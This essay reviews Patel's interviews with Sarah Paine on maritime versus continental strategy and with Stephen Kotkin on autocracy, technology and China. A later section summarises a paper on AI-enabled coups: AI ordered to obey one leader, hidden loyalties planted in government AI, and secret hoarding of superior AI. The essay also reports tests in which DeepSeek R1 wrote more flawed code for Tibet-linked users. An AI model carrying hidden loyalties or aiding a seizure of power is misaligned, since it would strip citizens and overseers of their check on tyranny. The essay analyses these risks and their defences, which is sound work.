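The September 2025 lecture uses Britain in the Second World War to show how a maritime power fights. German ships had to leave port through the Baltic and the North Sea, so the Royal Navy could cut off Germany's trade and force it to live on its own resources and those of the territory it conquered. Germany could not blockade Britain in return, because much of Britain's coast faces the open ocean. Germany could only attack merchant ships at sea, which is called commerce raiding. This nearly succeeded because Britain imported its oil and about half its food.

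When France fell in 1940, Germany gained submarine bases on the Atlantic, and the British had to escort convoys 400 miles farther west. From the summer of 1941 until February 1942, British codebreakers could pass on the contents of German naval messages within 36 hours. This allowed convoys to steer away from waiting submarines and may have saved up to two million tons of shipping. The Germans then added a fourth rotor to their Enigma cipher machines, and the British could not read the messages for most of 1942. When the United States entered the war, the submarines at first had easier targets, because Admiral Ernest King did not want his navy escorting merchant ships and the lights of coastal towns silhouetted the ships at night. King changed his mind after more than a million tons of shipping were lost in three months.

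In May 1943 Germany lost 41 submarines, and Admiral Karl Dönitz withdrew the rest from the North Atlantic. Paine credits codebreaking, radar, new escort ships and small aircraft carriers that gave convoys air cover all the way across. Germany had radar too, contrary to Paine's claim that it never did, but the Allies had better sets for finding submarines. She adds that American shipbuilding may have mattered even more, since Germany could not sink ships as fast as American yards launched them.

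With supplies crossing the Atlantic, the Allies could choose where to fight. Paine draws on Julian Corbett, a British naval theorist who wanted Britain to stay off the main front in the First World War. Corbett looked for places overseas that Britain could reach more easily by sea than the enemy could by land, and he wanted to send only troops whose loss Britain could withstand. Norway did not meet these conditions in 1940 because Germany had better access, but North Africa did. Allied forces sank the tankers supplying General Rommel, and victory there opened the way to Sicily, Italy and eventually Normandy. The British army suffered about half as many deaths as in the First World War.

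Britain could fight this way only because the Soviet Union was fighting on the main front, where it faced between two-thirds and three-quarters of German ground forces. When the Allies landed in Normandy, the Soviet army was tying up 228 Axis divisions, compared with 58 in western Europe and Italy. The winning coalition included the largest continental power in the world, so the war is weak evidence that maritime powers can win without a continental ally.

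Patel doubts that strategy decided the war. The Axis had about a quarter of the Allies' combined GDP, and he argues that without radar or codebreaking the war would have lasted longer but ended the same way. Paine replies that removing any one factor would have changed the outcome of the Battle of the Atlantic, an argument she calls the game of takeaway, but Patel was asking about the whole war. Her better example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5, in which Japan beat a much larger economy because its own aims were limited and Russia had troubles at home. Hitler's aims were not limited, and Patel has the stronger case about that kind of war. By Paine's own figures, the United States made about $100 billion worth of munitions while Germany made less than $40 billion.

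### Russia and China behind narrow seas

Paine thinks today's Russia and China are in a position like Germany's. Russian warships can leave the Black Sea only through straits that Turkey controls, and the Baltic only by passing NATO members. Ukraine, with hardly any navy, has used drones, aircraft and shore-based weapons to drive Russia's Black Sea Fleet from Sevastopol to Novorossiysk. China has 13 neighbours by land and seven by sea, and its ports open onto shallow waters crowded with islands. Its neighbours could close those waters with the same kinds of weapons and some submarines. Many of them could keep trading, because Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Taiwan also have coasts on the open ocean.

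This is also Paine's reply to people who say that China's large navy and huge sea trade make it a maritime power. She compares the navy to the fleets that Germany built before each world war and could not reliably use. She considers the trade a weakness, because China depends on imported energy and food even more than Germany did. When Patel took her to mean that Russia and China are now as badly placed as the Axis was, she narrowed her claim. She said she was not predicting who would win a war, only that both countries are much more vulnerable to blockade than their opponents. Patel then suggested that China, with its lead in manufacturing and shipbuilding, may be in the position America held in World War II. Paine asked in reply which war he had in mind and what winning it would mean.

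Arena Magazine's *Mahanian Mania*, named after the American naval strategist Alfred Thayer Mahan, accepts that China cannot yet project naval power overseas, but argues that it is a shipbuilding and manufacturing superpower and may soon be able to keep the US Navy out of Chinese waters. The economist John Quiggin (2024) has a more basic objection. In *The end of maritime power*, a reply to another of Paine's interviews, he agrees that the distinction between maritime and continental powers matters but thinks the age of maritime dominance is over, chiefly because ships are an old technology.

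An analysis from the Hoover Institution gives a reason to take Quiggin seriously. Land-based missiles and cheap drones now let regional powers and their proxies threaten narrow passages that carry much of the world's trade. Paine uses the same weapons as evidence against China's navy, but if Taiwan and Japan can sink Chinese ships close to shore, China can also sink ships bound for Taiwan and Japan. Both sides could lose the use of those waters, and the outcome would then depend on which side could do without them longer.

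A coalition might also be hard to assemble. Patel noted that most of the world trades more with China than with the United States, so many governments would be reluctant to join an embargo. Paine replied that sanctions can work even if they leak, and that an attack on Taiwan would frighten China's neighbours. She conceded that nobody was rallying around the United States at the time, because it was treating its allies badly. This is a main theme of *By Land or by Sea*, which argues that tariffs, quarrels with Canada and Mexico, and talk of seizing Greenland show Washington drifting towards a continental outlook, which could leave it to face China alone. *Expanding the Margins for Success* (2025), a study of Corbett's ideas and American strategy since 1945, also warns that a dominant navy creates particular problems for keeping a coalition together.

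### How much does geography explain?

Maritime states have conquered a great deal of territory. Britain ruled India and took out wealth, as Paine mentions, and the United States expanded across a continent. In her lecture on Russia and China, Paine also describes Britain and France fighting the Opium Wars to make China trade on their terms. When Patel asked about the British Empire, she said that it was originally about trade and coaling stations, that British legal training helped later leaders use international law, and that Britain mostly negotiated its way out. These points distinguish the empire from Russia's, but they do not make the conquest of India positive-sum for Indians.

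Paine handles some other awkward cases by reclassifying them as continental. She writes that even Britain pursued a continental strategy in the First World War. In her account, the United States also followed a continental paradigm until Mahan persuaded it to look to the sea. If maritime powers become continental whenever they behave badly, no conquest by a maritime power can count against the theory.

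Japan is the best test because its geography has not changed. Paine says it prospered as a trading nation, seized an empire on the Asian mainland in the 1930s, then returned to trade after 1945 and grew rich. Its changes of course must therefore have come from its leaders and institutions. Governments can also change at least some of the conditions that Mahan lists for a maritime power. These include a moat and reliable access to the sea, but also good internal transport, a busy coast, a commercial economy and a stable government that supports trade.

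Patel argued to Paine that if trade beats conquest, it does so for every country, whatever its geography. Paine agreed in effect, saying that she stresses geography because most people, including those who buy navies, forget to look at it. Her theory is best treated as two claims. The first, about which fleets can get out of port in wartime, is specific, and the German case supports it well. The second, that trade under rules is more profitable than conquest, rests on economic history and applies to landlocked countries too. A Foreign Affairs podcast summary calls China continental "in most but not all ways", which is a suitable qualification.

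### Tools for reading a rival

Paine's other ideas do not depend on the theory. She defines grand strategy as the integration of all relevant instruments of national power in pursuit of national objectives. She contrasts President Eisenhower, who had officials argue for rival courses of action in front of him, with Japan's leaders before the Pacific War, who ignored a finance minister's warning that they could not afford their plans. When Patel suggested that factions explain more than strategies do, Paine replied that the factions are arguing about what the strategy should be.

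Paine uses the term "half-court tennis" for making foreign policy while looking only at one's own side. Her example is the American tariff of 1930, which Congress passed to protect jobs at home without considering how countries that depended on trade would respond. She says Japan concluded that it needed an empire and invaded Manchuria the next year. The tariff can only be part of the explanation, because Japanese army officers in Manchuria began the invasion without approval from Tokyo.

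"Death ground" comes from a translation of the Chinese strategist Sun Tzu. People are on death ground when they expect to die if they give in, so they fight even against poor odds. Many Ukrainians welcomed the German army in 1941 after Stalin's famine, until the Germans began shooting them and burying them in mass graves. Paine applies the term separately to leaders and populations. Japan's wartime leaders expected execution if they lost, but ordinary Japanese gradually learned that defeat would not kill them. The idea is less useful for prediction. When Patel asked why the firebombing of Tokyo had not put civilians on death ground, Paine said she did not know and suggested that years of war had exhausted them.

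A pivotal error is a decision after which a country cannot get back to where it was. In 1941 Japan was already overextended in China and wanted to cut off foreign help to the Chinese. Its leaders expected a sharp blow at Pearl Harbor to make the United States back away. Instead, the attack gave China powerful allies across the Pacific. Paine also counts Putin's full invasion of Ukraine in 2022 as a pivotal error. Yet in the 2025 lecture she told Patel that people call a gamble a blunder because it failed, and call similar gambles brilliant when they succeed. The term is therefore most useful before a decision, as a prompt to ask whether anyone could undo it.

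She also tells Patel that calling an opponent stupid explains nothing. Xi Jinping may accept slower growth because he cares more about keeping the Communist Party in power. Later in the same interview, though, she calls Xi's handling of Covid stupid. When Patel asks whether expanding NATO provoked Putin, she speaks mainly about what eastern Europeans wanted and had good reason to fear. He suggests that this is itself half-court tennis, because the risk of nuclear war mattered more. She replies that the West had hoped Russia would join in and grow rich through trade. Paine offers serious defences of the policy but says little about how Moscow was likely to react to a larger NATO.

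### Why American aid pleased neither India nor Pakistan

In Patel's *The war for India*, Paine recommends asking three questions about every country that might become involved in a dispute: who its main adversary is, what its main objective is, and which theatre it cares about most. The table applies these questions to South Asia during the Cold War. The adversaries listed are the ones Paine names, but some of the objectives and theatres are inferred from her account.

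| Country | Main adversary | Objective in the region | Theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Soviet Union | Bases for watching Soviet missiles; a joint front against communism | The Soviet Union's southern edge |
| Pakistan | India | Kashmir, and arms to use against India | Kashmir |
| India | Pakistan, and increasingly China after 1962 | Keeping Kashmir and its northern border | Kashmir and the Himalayas |
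| Soviet Union | United States, then China from 1969 | A counterweight to China | The Chinese border |
| China | United States, then the Soviet Union from 1969 | A secure hold on Tibet; a distracted India | Tibet and the Himalayas |

India and the Soviet Union came to share a rival in China, and Pakistan and China shared one in India. No country in South Asia shared America's rival, but Washington hoped that aid would persuade India and Pakistan to settle their quarrel and turn against the communists.

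In the 1950s Eisenhower armed Pakistan as part of a chain of alliances around the Soviet Union. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, warned that Pakistan would use the weapons against India, and Eisenhower later admitted that arming Pakistan had been a terrible mistake. When the United States helped India after its defeat by China in 1962, Pakistan moved closer to China. When India and Pakistan fought in 1965, the United States stopped supplying arms to both. Pakistan, which depended on them more, felt betrayed and in 1968 ended the lease on an American listening post. In 1967 the United States sent India a fifth of the American wheat crop during a famine. But President Johnson, angry about India's position on Vietnam, released each shipment at the last moment, and Indira Gandhi, by then prime minister, resolved that India would never beg for food again. In 1971 she signed a security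 pact with the Soviet Union.

The bases were still useful because, before satellites could photograph Soviet missile sites, the United States needed places from which to fly spy planes and intercept signals. Paine told Patel that covering the whole Soviet Union justified offending India. American aid bought access to the bases, but it could not make Pakistan and the United States share an enemy. Officials could have seen this at the time, because Nehru had told them what Pakistan would do with the guns.

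One American effort that did work was the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960. India and Pakistan divided the rivers they both needed for irrigation, and the United States offered half of the billion dollars the dams would cost. Neither country had to change its view of the other. In the lecture, released in January 2025, Paine said that no terrorist attack had ever derailed the treaty. India suspended it three months later, after an attack in Kashmir.

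Patel objected that main adversaries can change, as they did when China and the Soviet Union, both communist, fell out. Paine advises reassessing early and often. Her own view of Russia shows how hard it can be to identify a main adversary. In one lecture she says that Putin's real problem is China, and later that his main adversary is Ukraine. She thinks he should fear China, but he is acting against Ukraine. An analyst who wants to predict a ruler's next move needs to know whom the ruler treats as the main adversary. Paine also expects China to turn on Russia eventually, but she gives no date, so events cannot yet prove her wrong.

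### How Paine studies

Paine has worked in archives in the Soviet Union, China, Japan and Taiwan. She compared their records for her dissertation on the Russo-Chinese border because each government was hiding different things. She reads well beyond her subject to find important facts she doesn't know she is missing, which she calls "unknown unknowns", after Donald Rumsfeld. She also reads dictators' speeches, because even dictators have to tell their followers what they intend.

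Paine suggests spending 30 seconds on the bibliography before choosing a book about another country. If it lists no sources in that country's language, she would put the book back. She asks how much anyone would trust a book about the United States that cited nothing in English. The check catches what she calls half-court tennis, analysis that ignores the other side, though a writer can cite Chinese documents and still misread them. By the same standard, Paine's account of Xi rests on weaker evidence than her account of Stalin's dealings with Mao, because Russia and China have closed the archives she once used.

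Paine thinks that learning a language shows how its speakers categorize the world, and that writing a book forces an author to decide what she believes and why. She considers changing one's mind a strength. She is also more willing than many commentators to say that she does not know. When Patel asked her to estimate the odds of a war over Taiwan and to judge the Chinese army's competence, she declined to do either.

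Paine has spent decades at an institution that teaches strategy to officers, but she does not claim that her teaching has prevented any bad decisions. When Patel asked whether the work of scholars like her reaches the people who decide on wars, she said she had "no idea about the pipeline" and that he would have to ask the officers. In a later session, she told him that most of her students never reach the highest ranks.

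### What carries over to AI

Paine asks engineers to consider whether their technologies favour dictatorships or democracies, though Patel thinks this is hard to know in advance. She expects that a war would destroy Taiwan's chip foundry before China could capture it, and she argues that sanctions are good at setting back a rival's technology. She does not analyse competition in AI, and the inferences that follow are not hers.

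Her argument for alliances applies to chips. The United States cannot withhold the most advanced chips on its own, because it relies on TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. A government that wants Dutch help with export controls has a practical reason not to threaten Denmark over Greenland. But applying the three questions from her India lecture suggests that these partners may want different things. Taiwan's main adversary is China, South Korea's is North Korea, and the Netherlands probably worries most about Russia. Washington would repeat its South Asian mistake by assuming that they all see Chinese AI as it does. It may have to offer them something they want for their own reasons, as it did with the dams on the Indus.

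Her argument for sanctions applies less well to AI. It depends on small losses compounding over generations, but an economy that grows at 3 per cent a year instead of 5 is less than 4 per cent smaller after two years. People who expect the decisive period in AI to last only a few years cannot rely on this slow compounding. Chip controls would have to work faster, by denying China a particular input that it cannot soon replace. The geography in her theory also matters less for AI, because advanced chips usually travel by air and trained models travel as data.

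Patel observed that before Pearl Harbor, Japan treated American embargoes as a deadline for attack. Beijing might see a tightening chip embargo in a similar way. The pressure would build more slowly, because a data centre can run for years on the chips it has, while a fleet without oil soon stops sailing. But a government that expected its rival to gain a permanent lead in AI might believe it was on death ground, where it must fight to survive, and take risks that would otherwise make no sense. Paine's version of containment always leaves the other side a way back. American officials could likewise reduce the danger by saying which chips they would keep selling and what China could do to end the controls.

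## Stephen Kotkin on dictatorship, technology and China

Paine explains much of a government's foreign policy by its country's geography. Kotkin is more interested in how foreign competition changes a country at home. In Patel's interview *How Stalin became the most powerful dictator in history*, Kotkin argues that states modernize because their rivals force them to. A country whose rivals have steel ships must build its own or take orders from them, as Japan learned when American warships arrived in the 1850s.

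Tsarist Russia usually reformed after losing a war. It freed the serfs in 1861, after the Crimean War. In 1905, after defeat by Japan and a wave of strikes and peasant revolts, Nicholas II conceded a limited parliament. Both reforms stopped short of hurting the regime or its supporters. The freed serfs got less land than they could have, because the tsar relied on the landowners for political support. Nicholas regretted the parliament almost at once and tried to undo the concession.

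Kotkin thinks every modern autocracy faces the same dilemma. It needs modern industry, science and skilled people to compete abroad, but these threaten its rule at home. The tsar wanted steelworkers who would not strike and engineers who had no views on government. His officials were so afraid of students that they allowed no university in the Caucasus. Stalin, an excellent pupil, therefore went to a seminary, the highest education the region offered, where he began to read banned books.

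The Soviet Union handled the problem partly by isolating foreigners. Kotkin gave an example to the economist Tyler Cowen in *Stephen Kotkin on Stalin, Power, and the Art of Biography* (recorded November 2024). Soviet planners based the giant steel plant at Magnitogorsk on one in Gary, Indiana, and hired American engineers to help build it. They housed the Americans in cottages away from the town, partly to keep them apart from the local people. Kotkin stayed in one of the cottages, under constant surveillance, while doing research there in the 1980s.

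Kotkin said the Chinese Communist Party let people trade after Mao's death largely because the Cultural Revolution had wrecked its ability to plan. The party gave way grudgingly, with decrees that allowed people to sell onions but not potatoes. Patel objected that Deng Xiaoping had to push hard for special economic zones, and that China could have stayed as it was, like North Korea. Kotkin granted that policy played a part, and credited Deng with turning China from the Soviet economic model towards selling to American consumers, using investment that came through Hong Kong.

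Private business then grew strong enough to worry the party. Jiang Zemin invited capitalists to join it, hoping to control them, but party officials started seizing businesses for themselves. Xi Jinping has instead put party officials into private companies and punished owners who resist, as a warning to others. Kotkin expects the party to keep alternating between loosening and tightening control, since too much freedom produces rich men with power of their own, such as Alibaba's founder Jack Ma, and too much control reduces growth and jobs. This dilemma helps explain the party's changes of policy, but it can't be used to predict when a crisis will come, since China has lived with it for more than forty years while becoming the world's second-largest economy.

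### Does rivalry speed up adoption?

In his reading notes, Patel asks whether America will race China on AI and whether people overrate the regulatory and political barriers to the technology. Fear of a rival might push the United States to adopt AI faster than one would expect given the opposition at home.

Kotkin told Patel that France's political system would survive if another country beat it in AI, whereas for an autocrat, competition is a matter of survival every day. If he is right, rivalry should put more pressure on Beijing than on Washington.

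Russia's history also suggests that foreign competition would change some sectors much more than others. By 1900 the country was the fourth or fifth largest industrial power, yet most of its people were still peasants living much as they had since emancipation. Foreign competition had transformed the steel and arms industries but changed the villages little. In the United States, it might lead the armed forces to adopt AI quickly and companies to build data centres fast, while schools and hospitals change much more slowly.

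So far the American response has mostly been about whose AI to use. In September 2026 Congress advanced a bill to promote the adoption of American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Lawmakers are clearly concerned about China, but American companies were already adopting AI to save money, and some had chosen Chinese models. The bill is therefore weak evidence that rivalry can overcome opposition to AI itself.

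### Why a Leninist party cannot open halfway

Kotkin says China's system is indisputably Leninist, by which he means that one party keeps a monopoly on power. He leaves open how many of its leaders still believe in Marx. He thinks such a party can loosen and then retighten its control over the economy, but not over politics. If the leaders permit debate inside the party, someone will eventually say they would prefer a different party. The leaders can only answer that this is against the rules, which they have just invited people to question.

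He gives three cases: Hungary in 1956, Czechoslovakia in 1968 and the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev. The Soviet case is the strongest because only Gorbachev's reforms ran their full course. Soviet troops crushed the other two, so nobody knows how the Czechoslovak experiment would have ended if Moscow had left it alone.

Taiwan's former ruling party, the Kuomintang, shows that a party can survive losing its monopoly on power. It organized itself on Leninist lines in the 1920s with Soviet advice, though it was never communist. It legalized opposition in the late 1980s, lost the presidency in 2000 and won it back in 2008. This still fits Kotkin's claim that a monopoly cannot be partial, because the party did lose its monopoly. When Patel raised Taiwan and South Korea, Kotkin answered that such successes are rare and have misled people about everywhere else.

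China's leaders have drawn the same conclusion from Gorbachev as Kotkin has, and party schools teach the case to all officials. Kotkin thinks that without this warning China might have tried political reform. So his rule may hold in China partly because China's leaders believe it.

### Computers instead of reform

Soviet leaders tried modest market incentives in 1965, with poor results. Three years later the Prague Spring convinced them that reform could end the system. Kotkin says this left them with "technological fantasies". They hoped computers could gather better information from the factories and calculate better plans, so that the party would not have to give anything up.

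The Soviet planned economy that computers were supposed to perfect hardly existed. Kotkin told Cowen that planners controlled some scarce goods and directed them to favoured factories, mostly military ones. Everyone else relied on the black market, and even arms producers had to look there for ball bearings the plan had not supplied. The steel plant at Magnitogorsk had pollution controls but left them off because they lowered output, and bonuses depended on output. A computer could have reported the plant's tonnage to Moscow faster, but it would not have changed the managers' incentives.

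Soviet science was first-rate. The Siberian research city of Akademgorodok had strong institutes, including in cybernetics, the study of control and information. But the industry around it was mining and old-fashioned metalworking, which had little use for what the scientists discovered.

Kotkin calls the Chinese party's faith in technology the same "eternal fantasy". He admits that one earlier failure is little evidence, but the comparison is also weaker than he allows, because China has market prices and private companies and so does not need AI to replace a market. DeepSeek, China's best-known AI developer, grew out of a hedge fund, and the political scientist Victor Shih says its money came mainly from private investors.

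His second objection is about political legitimacy, the acceptance by citizens and officials that a regime has the right to rule, so that they obey without constant force. Economic growth can provide some legitimacy, but growth slows down. Kotkin also rejects the common idea that the Chinese people have made a bargain with the party, giving up freedom in return for rising incomes, because they have no court in which to sue the party if it fails to deliver.

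Patel objected that Stalin had little growth to offer in his early years and increased repression instead, and that harsh crackdowns generally seem to work. Kotkin replied that the Soviet leaders are dead and their system is gone. But the system lasted about seventy years, and almost any regime will look illegitimate if the test is whether it eventually falls. Kotkin had also said earlier that a communist regime can fail at everything else as long as it suppresses political alternatives. His two statements are compatible only if legitimacy matters at particular moments, and he went on to describe one such moment.

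### The political bank run

In February 1917 workers in the Russian capital, many of them women, went on strike and marched for bread. The tsar's secret police was far too small to stop them, so the government called out the army. The soldiers were peasants. Many of the workers had been peasants until recently, and some still returned to the soldiers' villages for the harvest. According to Kotkin, the army decided not to shoot.

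The actual sequence was slightly different and supports his argument even better. On 26 February, by the Russian calendar of the time, soldiers did fire and killed dozens of people. Men of the Volynsky regiment, which had done some of the shooting, mutinied the next morning, and other regiments joined them within hours. Nicholas abdicated later that week.

Kotkin compares the collapse of a dictator's power to a run on a bank. A bank with stone columns looks solid until its customers begin to doubt that it has their money, and then they all try to withdraw it at once. A dictator's order has to pass through many people before anyone fires a shot, and each of them obeys partly because he expects the others to obey. Once he stops expecting that, refusing becomes safer, and the dictator can lose power in days.

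The same reasoning explains why these runs are so rare. Kotkin asked Patel to imagine the two of them as officials under Stalin. One says that Stalin is ruining the country and must go. The other agrees but cannot tell whether Stalin has sent his colleague to test him, so the safe course is to report the conversation. Stalin offered to resign six times in the 1920s. Each time the men around him begged him to stay, and within a decade or so he had killed nearly all of them.

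A government can also stop a run early. In 1989 the commander of China's 38th Group Army, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The party removed him, and other officers carried out the order. Kotkin says that nobody can predict when enforcers will refuse, which makes the idea hard to use for forecasting. An analyst can at least ask how many people an order depends on and how much they have in common with the people it targets.

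### If machines do the enforcing

All of this depends on Kotkin's premise that people, not AI, carry out repression. He told Patel that the enforcers grew up in neighbourhoods and went to school with other people.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper for the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar dispute how long that will remain true. Like Kotkin, they observe that anyone who wanted to seize or keep power has needed many others to cooperate, and that this has been a check on tyrants. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group could manage without that cooperation. A head of state might order that military AI obey him personally. Someone at an AI company might build a hidden loyalty into systems that the government later installs. Or a few people might keep to themselves AI that is far better than anyone else's at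 planning, hacking or designing weapons.

The argument is sound but limited. The soldiers who mutinied in 1917 had families and villages, which a machine built to obey would not have. But no government can yet hold a city without human troops, so the paper describes a possible future and does not refute Kotkin's account of the past.

AI could weaken the check well before then, because software can already do much of the reading and listening that repression requires, though arrests still need people. The tsarist secret police employed educated men to read Lenin's tracts and write summaries, "like AI would do now", Kotkin says. Stalin, by contrast, had to build an enormous police force to drive a hundred million peasants into collective farms. A regime that used such software would become safer from plots among its officials sooner than from crowds in the street. Discontented officers would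 also find it harder to discover that they agree.

A ruler with an army of obedient machines would have fewer soldiers to worry about, but much more reason to worry about the engineers he would newly depend on to train and maintain the machines. Chinese leaders seem well aware of this. In Patel's *Xi Jinping's paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, released in May 2025, Shih says the party is afraid that somebody, possibly one of its own members, will use AI to take its power. He cites a Davos speech in which Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier he regards as responsible for AI, said roughly that China should not go all out on AI without also developing the brakes.

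Davidson and his colleagues also worry about democracies, which Kotkin mostly leaves out. Kotkin told Patel that if the United States and China can avoid a world war, the democracies will win in the long run because their system is better. This assumes that democratic leaders will still need the consent of soldiers and officials. The paper recommends designing government AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and auditing it for hidden loyalties. These measures are meant to make AI able to refuse, as the soldiers Kotkin describes could.

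### Chinese AI since 2023

Near the end of his 2023 interview with Paine, Patel said that China was behind in language models because it is so hard to stop them from saying anything bad about the Communist Party. This is a version of the modernization dilemma, with the model in place of the engineer who has opinions. The argument has not held up well, and by 2025 Patel was telling Shih the opposite, that developers can just teach an AI not to say certain things.

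American companies now build products on Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China reported in November that low cost, easy customization and near-frontier performance were driving the trend. They focused on open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, as the committees' main examples.

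IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Each day, Chinese models help with about 80,000 of Airbnb's exchanges with guests and hosts, and another Qwen model summarizes some 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies say they have paid the Chinese developers nothing.

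The committee chairmen introduce their findings with a historical analogy. "The United States has seen this movie before," they write, referring to the cheap network equipment from Huawei and ZTE that later cost billions of dollars to remove. The comparison partly holds, because DoorDash estimates that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system. But a model downloaded to Airbnb's own servers would keep working if Alibaba disappeared, and removing it would not require sending crews to thousands of radio masts. The chairmen's stronger point is that a model may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss.

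China's most visible shortage is in computing power, and it is unrelated to censorship. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of the country's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

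Censorship does seem to cause faults in unexpected tasks without making a model much less capable overall, though the evidence is patchy. Airbnb's satisfaction proves little, because a chatbot that answers questions about holiday rentals will rarely need to discuss Tibet. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published tests of DeepSeek's R1 model on programming tasks. R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19 per cent of the time in ordinary requests, but 27 per cent when told that the customer was an industrial firm in Tibet. It refused 45 per cent of requests for software for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that Beijing bans. The researchers suspected a side effect of political training, not deliberate sabotage. But the American company Perplexity had retrained R1 earlier that year to answer questions on censored subjects and reported no loss of reasoning ability.

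Shih expects human oversight to be the greater burden. He told Patel that the party will want people in every agency and company that uses AI to check what it produces, however well its developers have trained it, and to be ready to stop it. He is "all but certain" that someone at DeepSeek's headquarters can already shut its AI down. He infers this from how the party treats other large Chinese internet companies, all of which have a team that can do so. Patel countered that Chinese companies adopted DeepSeek's models as fast as they could, with official encouragement, and that strict censorship did not prevent China from producing TikTok.

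Kotkin's dilemma holds up better against all this than Patel's 2023 version of it. Kotkin said only that a dictatorship would fear the independence that comes with advanced technology, not that it could not acquire the technology. Shih describes that fear in the present leadership. He thinks the party will accept slower growth to avoid losing any power, even when its survival is not at stake. If he is right, Chinese AI will keep improving but will spread more slowly wherever its use would let people act without asking permission.

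### Every lesson has its opposite

Patel put it to Kotkin that for every apparent lesson from such cases, there is an equal and opposite one. Russian liberals refused to work with Pyotr Stolypin, the tsar's authoritarian but reforming prime minister, and eventually got the Bolsheviks, which suggests accepting the lesser of two evils. But German conservatives thought they were doing that when they brought Hitler to power to keep out the communists.

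Kotkin explained how each case worked rather than offering a general rule. Russian liberals wanted a constitution, but millions of peasants wanted land. Pyotr Durnovo, the interior minister who put down the revolution of 1905, warned the liberals that toppling the tsar would bring on a social revolution that would sweep them away too. In Germany more peasants already owned land, so the army could use them to crush left-wing risings in the cities. The danger there came from the right, because traditional conservatives invited the Nazis into government believing they could control them, and the Nazis then entrenched themselves in power.

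Even the Russian half of Patel's contrast is doubtful. By Kotkin's account the tsar wanted no gradual reform, and an assassin killed Stolypin in 1911, so liberals who backed Stolypin might have gained nothing. Kotkin does not spell it out, but in both cases the value of a deal with a lesser evil depends on whether the weaker partner can still stop the stronger one afterwards. German conservatives let Hitler's party take charge of the police in Prussia, the largest German state, and soon had no way to stop him.

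People of Xi's generation drew very different lessons from the Cultural Revolution. Shih says that some Chinese who suffered in it decided the party was too dictatorial, and many of them left for the United States. Xi, whose family also suffered, apparently learned never to be on the losing side.

Patel is less careful in his notes. He wonders why Stalin's rivals did not publicize Lenin's written advice to remove him, and is reminded of OpenAI's directors, who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 with little explanation beyond a remark about his candour. He concludes that there should be "no half measures". But some of the rivals did openly oppose Stalin. Lev Kamenev attacked his leadership at the party congress of December 1925, and he and Grigory Zinoviev then joined Trotsky in an opposition that Stalin had defeated by the end of 1927. Stalin controlled party appointments by then, and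 most of the delegates sided with him. OpenAI's directors had the legal right to remove Altman and used it, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The directors' defeat is much closer to Kotkin's bank run, in which an order fails because the people needed to carry it out refuse.
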